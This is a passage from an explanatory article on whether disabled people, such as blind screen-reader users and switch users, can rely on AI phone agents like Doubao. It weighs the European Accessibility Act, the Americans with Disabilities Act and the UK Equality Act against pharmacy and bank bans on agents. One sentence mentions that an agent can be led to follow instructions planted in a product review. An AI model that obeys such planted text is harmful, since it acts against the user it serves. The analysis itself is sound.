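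An app may lock out owners of a phone with an AI agent even if they don't use the agent. On September 24, NaviX Ultra owners reported that the game Honor of Kings warned them about their device and logged them out when they tried to sign in. Doubao's developers said the assistant had not operated any of Tencent's game systems, and the cause remains unconfirmed. A similar lockout from a banking app would be more serious, because a blind customer could lose both the agent and her usual way of banking with a screen reader.

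An agent that works across apps by voice could be very useful to blind people in China, but there appear to be no published accounts by blind people who have used Doubao. The reports concern early adopters, and none describes testing it with a screen reader. The SAEP rules, as Lü and Yicai Global describe them, distinguish between apps, pages and actions but not between users. A developer who wanted to block reward-collecting bots but allow disabled people's agents would need another way to tell them apart.

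### Whether disability law gives a right to use an agent

Suppose the pharmacy's terms forbid agents, and it locks the woman's account after an agent places her order. She might argue that the ban discriminates against her as a disabled customer. No court appears to have decided such a case under European, American or British disability law. These laws clearly require businesses to deal with barriers in their services, but it is unsettled whether that includes letting a customer's own agent use those services.

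**The European Accessibility Act** is a 2019 directive that EU countries have applied through their own laws since June 28, 2025. It covers new smartphones and their operating systems, online shops and consumer banking, among other things. Covered businesses must make their apps perceivable, operable, understandable and robust (assistive technology can interpret them reliably). Very small service companies are exempt, and no business has to meet a requirement that would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally change its service.

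The Act defines assistive technology broadly enough to include software that compensates for an impairment. The woman could argue that her agent fits this definition, and that an app that blocks it isn't robust. The pharmacy could reply that its app already works with TalkBack, and that the Act requires an accessible service but doesn't entitle each customer to choose the software she uses to reach it. The pharmacy probably has the stronger argument if its app is accessible. If the app isn't accessible, the pharmacy is in breach whether or not it allows agents, but the authorities might simply tell it to fix the app.

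**The Americans with Disabilities Act** bars businesses open to the public from discriminating against disabled customers. Courts disagree about whether this covers companies that exist only online. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed a blind man to sue Domino's over a website and app that he couldn't order from with his screen reader. The court reasoned that the Act applied because the website and app connected customers to physical restaurants. A pharmacy chain with physical stores is in a similar position.

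The Act requires businesses to make reasonable changes to their policies when disabled people need them, unless a change would fundamentally alter the service. A ban on agents is a policy, so a customer could ask for an exception. The federal rules on mobility devices offer a helpful comparison. A shop must admit wheelchairs, and must generally also admit disabled people on less familiar powered devices, such as Segways, unless it can show that the devices are incompatible with legitimate safety requirements based on actual risks rather than speculation. By analogy, a pharmacy would have to show that her agent creates a real risk of fraud or wrong orders, and a general dislike of bots would not be enough.

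The analogy is limited because an AI agent, unlike a Segway, can collect other people's data or follow instructions in a product review. Federal rules also let a business choose how it communicates with disabled customers, as long as the method is effective. If the pharmacy answers its phone promptly and takes orders that way, a court might find that the woman doesn't need the agent.

**The UK's Equality Act 2010**, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments when one of their practices puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. They must plan for disabled customers before anyone complains. This may be the most promising of the three laws for agent users, because compliance depends on how much worse off a disabled person is, not only on whether the app meets a technical standard.

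A switch user could rely on that. The pharmacy's app may work perfectly with his switch and still take him ten times as long to use as anyone else. He could argue that a ban on agents keeps him at this disadvantage and that an exception would cost the pharmacy little. The pharmacy would point to security, the expense of checking agents and any other help it offers. Such facts determine what is reasonable, so a claim that would succeed against a shop might fail against a bank.

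He might also argue that locking his account punished him for something that arose from his disability. A business has a defence if it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have known, or if its action was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An automated security system may not be able to tell his agent from a fraudster's, so it would help his case if he had told the pharmacy in advance that he uses an agent and why.

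Loosemore (2026), who writes about public services in Britain, asks in *AI Agents Hit The Phones* whether accepting a phone call from an AI agent could count as a reasonable adjustment. Meta's assistant Muse began making such calls to American businesses for paying subscribers in November. Loosemore worries that people who don't need an adjustment will misuse the Equality Act. His blog post is speculative, but the worry is realistic. A service that can't tell who is disabled has to accept calls from every agent, refuse them all or ask people to disclose a disability.

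Refusing all agents is hard to justify when an app's owner can set narrower limits. A pharmacy could let agents search and fill a basket, but require the customer to approve the order in a way that works with her screen reader or switch. The pharmacy would have a stronger case for refusing an agent that pays without asking her.

A win against the pharmacy would settle only one of the four permissions. It wouldn't oblige Google to add the pharmacy's app to Gemini's list or Apple to let another company's agent operate an iPhone. The woman would have to bring separate claims against Google and Apple, and the legal basis for those is less clear. The European Act, for example, requires operating systems to be accessible, but Google and Apple can answer that TalkBack and VoiceOver already make theirs accessible.
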